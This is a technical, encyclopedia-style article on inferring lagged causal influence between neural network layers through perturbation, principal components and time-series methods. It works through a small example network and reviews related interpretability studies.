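# Inferring causal relations between neural network layers by perturbation and dimensionality reduction

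## What it means for one layer to cause changes in another

Inferring causal relations between neural network layers by perturbation and dimensionality reduction is a way to estimate which layers of a trained network influence which others, and after how many steps. Researchers change the numbers inside one layer while the network runs, record how the numbers in the other layers change, and compress those changes to a few dimensions. They then estimate the influences from the compressed record. The result is a layer graph, which has a node for each layer and an arrow for each estimated influence, labeled with its delay. The method draws on causal inference (the branch of statistics that deals with the results of deliberate changes), time series analysis, and interpretability (the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs). The combination has no settled name, and most published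 work uses only some of its steps.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a vector of numbers, combines them using learned weights, and outputs another vector, which is the layer's activation for a given input, token or time step. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, from input to output.

In the simplest networks each layer receives only the activation of the layer before it, so any influence of layer 2 on layer 5 has to go through layers 3 and 4. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, allow more. A transformer handles text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each token position it carries a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its own output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write this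 as

$$z_t^l = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m_t^l$$

where $z_t^l$ is the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $l$. The term $a_t^l$ is the output of the layer's attention block, which can draw on position $t$ and all earlier positions. The term $m_t^l$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small two-layer network that works on position $t$ alone. Because the outputs add up, whatever layer 2 contributes is still in the sum when layer 30 computes its output, unless something in between has cancelled it. So layer 2 can act on layer 30 without the help of any layer between them.

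### Interventions and effects

"Cause" needs a definition here, and the usual one in this literature comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A structural causal model is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from some of the others. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) gives the textbook form:

$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{Pa}_i, N_i)$$

$\mathrm{Pa}_i$ stands for the parents of $X_i$, the variables that enter its rule directly, and $N_i$ is a noise term independent of the others. The sign := marks an assignment, so changes to the right side affect the left but not vice versa.

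McGrath and colleagues use a version in which the rules are deterministic and all the randomness comes from a set of outside variables $u$, called the context. In a neural network, the input is $u$, the activations are the variables, and the layers' functions are the rules.

An intervention, which Pearl writes $\mathrm{do}(Z = z')$, replaces the rule for one variable with a constant and leaves every other rule alone. The variable no longer depends on its parents, and everything downstream is recomputed. An intervention can also replace the rule with a different rule. Adding random noise to a layer's activation does this, because the activation still depends on the earlier layers but now also depends on noise the experimenter chose.

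With that, an effect is a difference between two runs in the same context. The total effect on $Y$ of changing $Z$ from $z$ to $z'$ is

$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z = z')) - Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z = z))$$

and it includes everything that reaches $Y$ by any path. If $z$ is the value $Z$ takes anyway, the second term is simply the ordinary run, and the total effect is what interpretability researchers measure when they change an activation and compare. Applied to a layer, it is that layer's response: its activation in the perturbed run minus its activation in the unperturbed run on the same input.

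For the direct effect, the experimenter makes the same change to $Z$ but holds all the other variables, $M$, at the values $m(u)$ that they had in the ordinary run:

$$\mathrm{DE} = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z = z', M = m(u))) - Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z = z))$$

An effect of $Z$ on $Y$ is direct if it passes through no other variable, and indirect otherwise. Whether an effect is direct therefore depends on the choice of variables. In a layer graph, a direct effect is one that passes through no other layer in the graph, so dropping a layer can turn an indirect effect into a direct one.

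### An example network

Take a small network with three layers, A, B and C, that runs in steps. Layer A has two units, $a_1$ with variance 9 and $a_2$ with variance 1. Both have mean zero and take fresh values at every step, independently of each other. Layers B and C have one unit each:

$$b(t) = 0.8\,a_2(t-1) + \text{noise of variance } 0.36$$

$$c(t) = 0.5\,b(t-1) + \text{noise of variance } 0.75$$

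The noise variances give $b$ and $c$ a variance of 1 each ($0.64 + 0.36$ and $0.25 + 0.75$), which simplifies the arithmetic. A trained network usually has no noise of its own, so the noise terms stand for whatever else the input contributes to $b$ and $c$ through paths outside the graph.

Suppose $a_2$ is 0.5 at step 0, the noise in $b$ at step 1 is 0.1, and the noise in $c$ at step 2 is −0.2. Then $b(1) = 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5$ and $c(2) = 0.25 - 0.2 = 0.05$. If we instead intervene to set $a_2$ to 1.5 at step 0, one unit higher, and keep the noise the same, then $b(1) = 1.2 + 0.1 = 1.3$ and $c(2) = 0.65 - 0.2 = 0.45$. The noise cancels when we subtract one run from the other, so the intervention raises $c$ by $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ two steps later.

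To find the direct effect, we repeat the intervention but hold $b(1)$ at 0.5. Then $c(2)$ is 0.05, as in the ordinary run, so the effect of $a_2$ on $c$ is entirely indirect.

| From | To | Lag | Total effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_2$ | $b$ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| $b$ | $c$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $a_2$ | $c$ | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| $a_1$ | $b$ or $c$ | any | 0 | 0 |

The correct layer graph therefore has arrows from A to B and from B to C, each with lag 1, and no arrow from A to C. If nobody had recorded layer B, an arrow from A to C with lag 2 would be correct. The last row of the table shows that $a_1$ carries nine tenths of the variance of layer A but influences nothing, which can mislead later analysis.

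### Why the wiring does not settle the question

Anyone can read the effects in the example network from its two equations, and in a sense the same is true of real networks. McGrath and colleagues observe that the difficulties are almost the reverse of those in ordinary causal research. The investigator knows the complete causal model, down to single parameters, can intervene as often as needed, and can read every variable at once, which raises the question of what is left to infer.

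The wiring of a transformer rules out very few causal links from earlier layers to later ones. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), which analyses a language model with 70 billion parameters, treats each attention head (one of the parallel units inside an attention block) as having an edge to every later node, because the residual stream connects them all. With 32 layers, there are 496 possible arrows from an earlier layer to a later one. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that every feature has some effect on every feature in later layers, at the same token or a later one, so the task is to find the edges that matter. In the small model Pythia-70m, one such edge links an early feature that appears to mark plural subject nouns to a later feature involved in choosing plural verbs. Setting the first feature to its singular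 or its plural value gives very different distributions for the second.

The strength of one layer's effect on another is hard to guess from the weights, and experiments have produced surprises. McGrath and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named player plays. They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's preferred next token. The contributions of most later attention layers hardly changed, though the layers may have changed in ways that don't bear on that token. But in the examples they show, one later attention layer contributed more and partly made up for the loss, which they call the Hydra effect. Late MLPs that normally lower the preferred token's score also did so less, and the two changes together restored about 70%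 of the lost score in the middle layers.

Their toy version shows how much total and direct effects can differ. Let $y = x + f$, where $x$ normally equals the input $u$, and let $f$ be a backup that outputs 0 when $x = u$ and outputs $u$ otherwise. Setting $x$ to zero leaves $y$ unchanged because the backup supplies $u$, so the total effect is zero. If the backup is treated as a separate node and held at 0, setting $x$ to zero lowers $y$ by $u$, which is the direct effect. An investigator who measured only total effects would conclude that $x$ does nothing.

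The effect of a perturbation also depends on its direction. An activation is a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions (768 in the smallest OPT model), and a perturbation in one direction may carry through to the later layers while an equally large one in another direction dies out. In the example network, $a_2$ and $a_1$ illustrate this difference. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) studies the question for concepts. It measures how strongly a model expresses a concept by the probability that its output assigns to words for that concept, traces this quantity back to an intermediate activation, and splits the effect of moving the activation along a given structure into three constraints.

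The wiring determines which influences are possible, but their strength on real inputs and the directions that carry them must be measured. A researcher could measure every effect by intervening directly, but the number of runs multiplies with the number of layers, directions and delays. Estimating a graph from a smaller set of perturbations is therefore more practical.

### Observing and intervening

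Looking for patterns in ordinary forward passes takes less work than perturbing layers, but it yields a weaker kind of evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Position*, where they apply Pearl's ladder of causation to interpretability. The ladder has three rungs, and evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the rung above. Associational evidence, on the lowest rung, consists of statistics from a system that the researcher only observes. Interventional evidence, on the middle rung, comes from changes that the researcher controls. Counterfactual claims, on the top rung, are about what would have happened in one particular instance.

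Their running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If a classifier can predict refusal from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable there, but the layer may not compute it, since an earlier layer might drive both the activations and the behaviour. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer influences refusal under the tested conditions, though it may not be the only influence or a necessary one.

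In the example network, all three variables have variance 1, so the correlation between $a_2$ and $c$ two steps later is 0.4, the same as the causal effect of $a_2$ on $c$. An observer who sees $c = 1$ should therefore raise their best guess for $a_2$ two steps earlier by 0.4, but setting $c$ to 1 does not change $a_2$. In a real network, the order of the layers removes this ambiguity about direction. A more serious ambiguity remains because all layers process the same input, so any two of them can vary together without either acting on the other. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) draws the parallel with neuroscience, where recordings first map what the brain encodes and where, and researchers then need techniques such as optogenetics (switching chosen neurons with light) to establish what those neurons do.

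Joshi and colleagues list principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, as an associational method when the data come from forward passes alone. It can still be used in the procedure described here, where the data are responses to perturbations, but the compression adds no causal information to what the perturbations provide.

Studies often combine correlational and interventional evidence. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) draws edges between features in adjacent layers based on how their activity correlates across the tokens of a prompt, then ablates whole groups of linked features to see whether the output changes. The ablation provides causal evidence about the group as a whole, but the individual edges within it are still based only on correlation.

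Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. They call this a pilot study. They inferred the strength of each claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers in the field use partly out of convention, so the figure is better evidence of loose wording than of wrong results.

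Joshi and colleagues argue that replacing an activation never reaches the counterfactual rung by itself, because it lacks a structural model of everything else that produced that particular run. This is hard to reconcile with McGrath and colleagues. If the network is deterministic and the input is available, the network itself is the structural model, so rerunning the same input with one vector changed arguably does answer the counterfactual. This argument does not extend to a graph over a few principal components, because the components leave out part of each activation and a model of the components alone cannot hold that part fixed. It is safer to read such a graph as an interventional claim that perturbing one layer in a particular way changes another by a certain amount, on inputs like those tested.

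### The procedure in five steps

1. Perturb: change one layer's activation on purpose, for instance by adding random noise, and also run the same input without the change.
2. Record: store every layer's response.
3. Reduce: express each layer's responses in a few principal components.
4. Estimate lagged influence: for each pair of layers and each lag, estimate how far a change in one accounts for a later change in the other. A common criterion is Granger causality, which holds when the past of one series improves the prediction of another beyond what the other recorded pasts provide.
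5. Threshold and test: draw an arrow wherever the estimate exceeds a cut-off, then check the arrows against held-out interventions, perturbations that played no part in the estimate.

On the example network, a run that works should return the two arrows with lag 1 and nothing from A to C.

### Where the idea comes from

Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) described an early version of the approach, without principal components or lags, in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*. They wanted explanations of image classifiers that a person could follow, and reasoned that a causal model over single neurons would be correct but useless. So they first compressed the layers by inserting autoencoders at three or four points in a network. An autoencoder is a small network that compresses an activation into a code and then reconstructs the activation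 from that code. They trained each one to keep the classifier's output unchanged and to produce sparse, spatially smooth codes, hoping that each channel of the code would show something recognisable.

They then perturbed the network by setting each channel of each code to zero with probability 0.1 as images passed through, and recorded how later codes changed. They averaged each channel over the image, sorted the averages into two bins, and fitted a Bayesian network (a graph in which each variable's probability distribution depends on its parents) to the results. The fitted model let them rank channels by their expected effect on the classification. In a pedestrian detector, a channel that picked out a person's outline had an expected effect of 0.097, compared with 0.0007 for one that picked out feet.

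Harradon and colleagues' method has recognisable versions of the first three of the five steps, but its fourth step differs. They fixed the graph in advance, with every channel depending on all the channels of the previous coded layer, and estimated only the probabilities. Their data could therefore show that an influence was weak but could not remove its arrow from the graph. They also had no lags to estimate, because an image classifier makes a single pass per image. Their autoencoder codes were trained to preserve whatever the classifier's output depends on, while principal components preserve variance, whether or not anything downstream uses it (in layer A of the example network, the first component would be $a_1$). Principal components do, however, come from a standard calculation with no loss terms to balance, whereas Harradon and colleagues tuned the weights of their loss terms by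 inspecting the results.

A year later Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, stated formally that a feedforward network corresponds to a structural causal model, with the neurons of each layer as variables. They call this step trivial and credit 2017 work by Kocaoglu and colleagues with modelling networks as causal graphs. They were interested in attribution, meaning how much each input contributes to an output. They defined the average causal effect of an input neuron as the expected output when one sets that neuron to a given value, minus the average of that expectation over all the values it might take. To calculate this, they eliminated the hidden layers by substitution, leaving only inputs and outputs. This does not suit a layer graph, where the hidden layers are the object of interest. But they also treated recurrent networks, which feed their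 own state back in at each step, by unfolding them in time. Eliminating the hidden states then leaves arrows from inputs at one step to outputs at later steps, representing lagged influence.

The closest published match to the whole procedure is *Causal Graph in Language Model Rediscovers Cortical Hierarchy in Human Narrative Processing* by He and Toyoizumi (2023). They added random noise to a lower layer of the language model OPT-125m, reduced the perturbation and the response of a higher layer to 20 principal components each, and averaged the product of the two over the text at a range of token shifts. They then summed the absolute values over the shifts and kept the entries above the median as links. Their main result concerns layers 4 and 9. They did not hold the layers in between fixed, so they estimated a total effect. The nodes of their graph are single components, not layers. They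 judged the graph by whether it helped match the model to brain recordings, not by whether it predicted the result of a new perturbation.

More recent papers use other parts of the sequence. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reduces the residual stream to two principal components, moves activations to chosen points in that plane, and injects them back at various layers. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) intervenes on units of a language model and then runs an algorithm for lagged causal discovery, keeping only links that appear in at least 70% of 1,000 resampled datasets. A lag in that paper is one step of a task that the model works through, whereas a lag in He and Toyoizumi's work was a shift of one token. They summed over the shifts, so their final graph does not show the lags.

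## What counts as time inside a neural network

A lag is a number of steps, and a neural network has several kinds of step. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) describes a language model as three nested processes, which run through its layers, the tokens it generates and its training updates. Generating each token takes a full pass through the layers, and training changes the weights that the other two processes use. Recurrent networks add a fourth kind of step because they apply the same layers again at each time step of their input. The meaning of "lag 2" depends on which kind of step is counted, and so does the set of causal arrows that the architecture rules out.

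| Time axis | One lag | Arrows that cannot exist |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, in one forward pass | One layer | To an earlier layer |
| Token position, with the text fixed | One token | To an earlier token, or to the same or an earlier layer at any token |
| Time steps of a recurrent network | One step | To an earlier step |
| Training | One update of the weights | To an earlier update |

The example network has the recurrent kind of time axis, although it has no feedback connections. If its three layers ran in sequence within a single step, as a transformer's layers do, the arrow from A to B would have a lag of one layer but zero steps.

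### Depth

*A07 — Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy*, part of Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for testing interpretability claims, treats layer order as the time order that Granger causality requires. Activations in earlier layers are computed first, so they can serve as the "past" of activations in later layers.

The order of the layers fixes both the direction and the lag of every causal arrow. An arrow from layer 4 to layer 9 always has a lag of five layers. A lagged method can still detect whether layer 4 influences layer 9, but with layer order as the time axis, there is no delay to estimate.

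The number of lags the model needs depends on what the researcher records. The residual stream after layer 8, taken over all tokens, contains everything that layer 9 can use, so a model of the stream needs only lag 1. A model of each layer's own output needs longer lags, because that output stays in the stream and layer 2 can act directly on layer 30, at lag 28. The usual design gives the outputs of all earlier layers the same weight, as *Depth Memory* (2026) notes. In a newer design, Attention Residuals, each layer computes its own weights for the earlier outputs. *Residual Stream Duality in Modern Transformer Architectures* (2026) shows that a layer that attends to a limited number of earlier layers at one token position does the same calculation as ordinary attention over a short window of earlier tokens.

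### A decoder transformer on fixed text

In a decoder transformer, the usual kind of language model, each token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. Depth and token position both matter here, and Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, write the wiring as

$$h_i^{\ell} \to h_j^{\ell+1} \quad \text{for } i \le j$$

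where $h_i^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at token $i$ after layer $\ell$. Each step goes up one layer and either stays at the same token or moves to a later one. Longer paths are chains of such steps, so a change at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ can reach only higher layers, at token $t$ and later.

No arrow therefore runs from a later layer to an earlier one, however many tokens apart they are. If a researcher perturbs layer 20 at the first word of a long document, layer 10 does not change at any word. Layer 20 does not change at any other word either, because the model computes each layer at every position from the layer below. Since these effects are exactly zero, the researcher can use them later to test the cut-off for drawing an arrow.

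A lag measured in tokens is a distance in the text, since the model can process all the tokens of a text at once. Only attention can produce such a lag, because nothing else in the network moves information between tokens.

### Feedback through generated text

When the model writes its own text, the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token, the program samples one, and that token enters the bottom of the network at the next position. Later layers can therefore affect earlier ones. Tirosh and colleagues point out that this is the only route by which they can, and that it carries very little information. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most about 17 bits.

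The route is also all-or-nothing. Suppose a researcher perturbs layer 20 during generation and uses the same random draws in the perturbed and unperturbed runs. Layer 10 changes at the next position only if the sampled token changes. If it does, the two runs process different text from then on, and every layer's response mixes the effect of the perturbation with the effect of a different token.

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) added small random vectors to a prompt's embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. As the model generated text, the runs moved apart in occasional jumps. Jaca et al. see this as a sign of chaos and propose that attention drives it, but a changed token would also produce a jump. For a layer graph, giving both runs the same text is simpler, though it leaves out the feedback from generated tokens.

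Some transformers do have arrows that run downward. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) proposed a design in which the lowest layer can use the highest-level representations of earlier tokens. Tirosh and colleagues feed the next-token distribution, limited to its most likely tokens, back into the model. They tested this on a task that requires tracking five items through a series of reorderings. After 40,000 training steps, a standard two-layer transformer did no better than chance on sequences of 12 or more reorderings, while a two-layer model with feedback solved every length it had trained on, up to 16. An arrow from the last layer to the first with a lag of one token would be correct for the feedback model but an error for the standard one.

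### Recurrent networks

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network whose upper layers feed its lower ones. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network runs its three recurrent layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The third layer's output enters the first layer at the next tick, so an arrow from layer 3 to layer 1 with a lag of one tick is legitimate. Each layer also keeps its own state between ticks, so it can influence its own later activation.

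The ticks of this recurrent network are much closer to what time series methods expect. The network applies the same weights at every tick, and a game of 120 moves gives a series of 360 ticks. The effect of a perturbation can fade, though, so an effect measured one tick after the change may be gone twenty ticks later. When the researchers forced the network toward a worse plan and then stopped intervening, it usually formed a better plan and followed it.

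### Why depth makes a poor time series

Time series methods usually assume that one rule produces every step. A series of 1,000 steps contains 999 examples of the same transition, which all help estimate the same coefficients. A forward pass breaks this assumption because each layer has its own weights. Farid, like Jaca and colleagues, calls such a system non-autonomous, meaning that the rule itself changes from step to step. The series is also short, at 6 to about 100 layers by Farid's count.

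In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) found that the effect of a perturbation depended on the layer. They gave three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters prompts such as "four months from January is" and shifted activations toward the average for a different month. Shifting the activation at the starting month changed the models' preferred answer mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. Shifting the activation at the last token toward a different answer worked mainly in the last third. Questions about weekdays and clock times gave the same pattern. In the late layers, changing only the direction of the last token's activation was enough to change the answer, while changing only its length had almost no effect at any depth.

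The paper concludes that the models first process context and then form a prediction. Part of the pattern may follow from the architecture, because a change at the starting month can reach the answer only through attention in a later layer, and the later the layer where the change is made, the fewer such layers remain. Either way, a single coefficient for the effect of one layer on the next would average over two very different parts of the network.

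If the layers cannot share coefficients, each forward pass supplies only one example of each transition. Suppose a researcher keeps 20 principal components from each of 32 layers. Predicting one component of layer 32 takes 20 coefficients from layer 31 alone, or 620 from all 31 earlier layers. The researcher needs at least as many different inputs as coefficients, and in practice many more. *Transformer Dynamics* worked across inputs, correlating each unit's values in neighbouring layers over 1,000 samples. The estimate is then an ordinary regression for each pair of layers, and it keeps little of the time series except the order of the layers.

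*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It fits a linear operator to the layer-to-layer transitions for each topic, and cites earlier work in which a linear map aligned adjacent layers almost perfectly. But two steps can both be linear and still have different matrices. The residual stream also makes a good fit easy, since most of a layer's output was already in its input.

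Looped language models are an exception because they apply the same block of layers repeatedly. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) writes this as $z^{r+1} = F_\theta(z^r; x)$, where $z^r$ is the state after $r$ loops and $x$ is the input. Because $F_\theta$ stays the same, the loops can share coefficients, and a late layer in one loop can influence an early layer in the next. However, Blayney and Arroyo (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that in many of these models each layer settles at its own fixed point, after which further loops of an unperturbed run add little information.

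### Influence within a single step

When a recording has coarser time steps than the computation, a cause and its effect can fall into the same step. Statisticians call this instantaneous or contemporaneous influence, even though the effect takes time. *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization* (2016) describes it as a common problem in the sciences, where causes often act faster than they are measured. It is unavoidable when a transformer's time steps are tokens, because all the layers run within one token. Layer 4 can affect layer 9 at the same token, with lag 0, and a method that looks only at earlier tokens will miss this.

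Skipping steps can cause worse errors. Suppose a linear system follows $x_t = A x_{t-1}$ plus noise, where the matrix $A$ holds the direct effects. If a researcher records only every $k$-th step, the matrix linking consecutive records is $A^k$, as *Identifiability and Estimation of Structural Vector Autoregressive Models* (2017) derives. In the example network, $A$ has two nonzero entries, 0.8 from $a_2$ to $b$ and 0.5 from $b$ to $c$. $A^2$ has only one, $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ from $a_2$ to $c$, and $A^3$ is zero. A researcher who recorded every second step would therefore miss both correct arrows and find an arrow from A to C instead, even though layer B is in the data. Recording every third step would give an empty graph.

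Averaging over steps has a different effect from skipping them, and *Beware of Instantaneous Dependence in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes the two. If the researcher averages the example network's activity over pairs of steps, half of A's influence on B falls within the same pair and half in the next. The true coefficient of 0.8 at lag 1 becomes 0.4 at each of lags 0 and 1.

Same-step influence can also seem to run both ways. *Granger Causality in Extremes* (2024) describes a case where $X$ acts on $Y$ after one second and $Y$ acts back on $X$ a second later. Someone who records only the maximum of each two-second block may find a strong same-step effect in both directions. The Sokoban network would raise the same problem if a researcher averaged its three ticks into one record per move, because layer 1 acts on layer 3, which acts back on layer 1 before the move is over.

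Methods that allow same-step effects usually assume that these effects form no cycles, which *Ancestor regression in structural vector autoregressive models* (2024) calls a standard assumption. A transformer on fixed text satisfies it because influence between layers at the same token can only run from lower layers to higher ones. For other systems, the recording interval is worth checking, because *Rethinking Chronological Causal Discovery with Signal Processing* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) found that both classical and recent methods are sensitive to the sampling rate and window length.

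### Delayed and same-step relations between concepts

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, estimate both kinds of relation in language model activations. They treat the activation of one layer at token $t$ as a linear mixture of concepts $z_{t,i}$, and model each concept as

$$z_{t,i} = \sum_{\tau > 0} \sum_j B_{i,j,\tau}\, z_{t-\tau,j} + \sum_j M_{i,j}\, z_{t,j} + \epsilon_{t,i}$$

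The coefficients $B$ describe influence from $\tau$ tokens earlier, $M$ describes influence within the same token, and $\epsilon$ is noise. A penalty on the size of the coefficients pushes most of them toward zero. The paper proves that data of this form determine the concepts and the graph between them, under assumptions that include sparse relations and no cycles within a token.

They trained the model on activations from Pythia-160m over 50 million tokens, with lags of up to 20 tokens. One delayed relation links nationality adjectives to the nouns that follow them, with a coefficient of 0.81, and another links "appeals" to "affirmed" in legal texts. The same-token relations they show are weaker, with coefficients such as 0.23 between two features for partial legal citations and 0.02 between a month and a full date. For each pair of concepts they kept only the largest coefficient over all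 lags, so the final graph does not show the delay.

On legal text, the method's strongest relation had a coefficient of almost 20 standard deviations, compared with about half a standard deviation for a regression on standard features. The method clearly finds regularities that the regression misses, but they are hard to interpret as causes inside the network because all the concepts come from a single layer. On fixed text, a layer's output at one token cannot affect the same layer's output at another token, and one part of an output cannot affect another part of the same output. The "appeals" relation more likely reflects how courts write, together with computation in lower layers. The steering experiments tested the concepts but not the relations between them. The equation would suit a layer graph better if the variables came from several layers, with $M$ for influence at the same token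 and $B$ for influence that attention carries to later tokens.

### Steps of training

On the training axis, one lag is one update of the weights, or one pass through a set of updates. Most arrows between layers are possible, because the update to any layer's weights also depends on the other layers. A late layer can therefore influence an early one at the next update. Farid notes that each update changes the forward pass only by a small amount, proportional to the learning rate. A graph on this axis describes how parts of a network learn together, not how the trained network computes.

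Moldovan, Caţaron and Andonie (2024), in *Information Plane Analysis Visualization in Deep Learning via Transfer Entropy*, treated the order of training samples as time. They reduced each neuron's activation to one of two values and recorded one entry per sample. They then calculated transfer entropy between neighbouring layers, which measures how much the past of one series reduces uncertainty about the next value of another. Transfer entropy was highest in the last layers and fell as training went on. They caution that it is not a definitive test of causality.

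The paper's choice of time step is a more basic problem. A layer acts on the next one while both process the same sample, but the formula uses the first layer's value on one sample to predict the second layer's value on the following sample. The first value could influence the second only through a weight update between the samples. For the convolutional networks, each series was as long as one batch, and all the samples in a batch normally pass through the same weights, so no update would have happened within a series.

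Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking*, measured transfer entropy across training sweeps, with delays of 1 to 10 sweeps. Their classifier is a tensor network, a type of model from quantum physics built as a chain of small arrays, and the time series describe its three classes rather than layers. On clothing images, the part of the model for sneakers developed a few sweeps before the part for dresses, and the transfer entropy from sneakers to dresses stood out most. Pomarico and colleagues call this a statistically significant causal influence.

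The z-scores are modest. The largest over all pairs of features was 1.52, at a delay of three sweeps. Keeping only the most strongly developed features raised one score, at a delay of two sweeps, to 2.78. These scores compare the clothing images with a second task, satellite images of farmland, rather than with a case known to have no influence. The same training data and chain of arrays also drive all three classes, so sneakers could develop first and dresses later without either affecting the other.

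## Perturbing one layer

The first step is to change one layer's activation while the network runs. The researcher chooses the kind and size of the change, and both affect what the recorded responses mean.

### Four kinds of perturbation

If $h$ is the layer's activation on some input, the usual options are these:

| Perturbation | New activation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | $h$ plus a random vector | Which layers respond to this one, and to which directions in it? |
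| Push along a chosen direction $v$ | $h + \alpha v$ | How much does one unit of $v$ change elsewhere? |
| Removal (ablation) | Zero, or the average of $h$ | What depends on this layer's contribution? |
| Replacement | The activation from another input | Does the difference between two inputs at this layer carry over to other layers? |

Random noise requires no prior idea of what the layer represents, so it suits a first map of influences. But most random directions have little effect on the output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* measured how strongly the output of four language models responds to a small push in each direction of an activation. The sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or about 1% of all directions. Only about 1% of a random push's squared length falls in a subspace of that size. Other layers may still respond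 to the other directions, since the paper measured only the effect on the output.

A chosen direction gives a stronger signal than a random one. One common choice is the average activation on texts that express a concept minus the average on neutral texts. By the same paper's measure, the output was 90% more sensitive to such directions than to random ones of equal length. But each test shows only the effect of the direction used. In the example network, a researcher who pushed only along $a_1$ would miss the arrow from A to B.

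Removing a layer is a blunter test. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models and left the rest of the residual stream in place. Deleting the first layer ruined every model's predictions. They suggest that this layer extends the embedding, and that without it the later layers receive input very different from their usual input. Removing a layer can therefore have a large effect because the new input is unusual, regardless of what information the layer carried.

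Replacement substitutes values that the layer actually produces on a different input. The difference between the two inputs determines what the replacement tests. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) pairs true statements with false ones that differ only in the stated fact, so swapping a neuron's activation between the two transfers only what changed with that fact.

### Subtracting the unperturbed run

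Whatever the perturbation, each layer's activations also change with the input, usually by much more. The paired design removes this variation by subtracting the activations from an unperturbed run on the same input, which leaves only the response to the perturbation.

The example network shows how many fewer runs a paired design needs. Suppose a researcher raises $a_2$ by 1 and measures the effect on $c$ two steps later. The true effect is 0.4, but $c$ has a standard deviation of 1 even without perturbation. Comparing the averages of 100 perturbed runs and 100 unperturbed runs on other inputs gives a standard error of $\sqrt{2/100} \approx 0.14$, about a third of the effect. Reducing the error to 0.04 would take 1,250 runs in each group. In a paired design the noise cancels, so a single pair gives exactly 0.4.

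Subtraction also removes the ambiguity that a shared input creates in ordinary forward passes, because only the perturbation can make the two runs differ. This requires both runs to use the same text and the same random draws.

Even with pairing, inputs differ in how they respond. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* calculated the direction that would most promote each of 50 concepts in a given context. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts were nearly perpendicular. When a direction from one context was used in another, its alignment with the concept was less than 10% of that of the new context's best direction in early layers, and at most 40% in later ones. A fixed perturbation can therefore have opposite effects on two inputs and an average effect near zero, so the spread of the responses is worth reporting along with their mean.

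### Correlations change with the size of the noise

Some researchers add noise without keeping an unperturbed run for comparison, and then measure how layers vary together. The result depends on how they measure it. Suppose they add independent noise of variance 16 to each unit of A in the example network. The variance of $a_2$ rises from 1 to 17, and the variance of $b$ rises from 1 to $0.64 \times 17 + 0.36 = 11.24$. The correlation of $a_2$ with $b$ one step later is then

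$$0.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{17}{11.24}} \approx 0.98$$

compared with 0.80 before. The regression slope is the covariance divided by the variance of $a_2$, or $13.6 / 17 = 0.8$, exactly as before.

| Variance of added noise | Correlation, $a_2$ and $b$ | Slope | Correlation, $a_2$ and $c$ | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.4 |
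| 100 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.4 |

The network is the same in every row. A correlation measures what share of the variation in one quantity goes with variation in another, so it depends on how much noise the researcher adds. With enough noise, even a very weak influence produces a correlation near 1. In paired data from this network, the correlation would be 1 at any noise level, because only the noise varies. The slope, which measures how much $b$ changes per unit of $a_2$, is a property of the network.

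The average product of perturbation and response, which He and Toyoizumi used, also grows with the noise. In paired data from the example, it would be $0.8 \times 16 = 12.8$ for $a_2$ and $b$. Dividing by the noise variance of 16 gives back 0.8.

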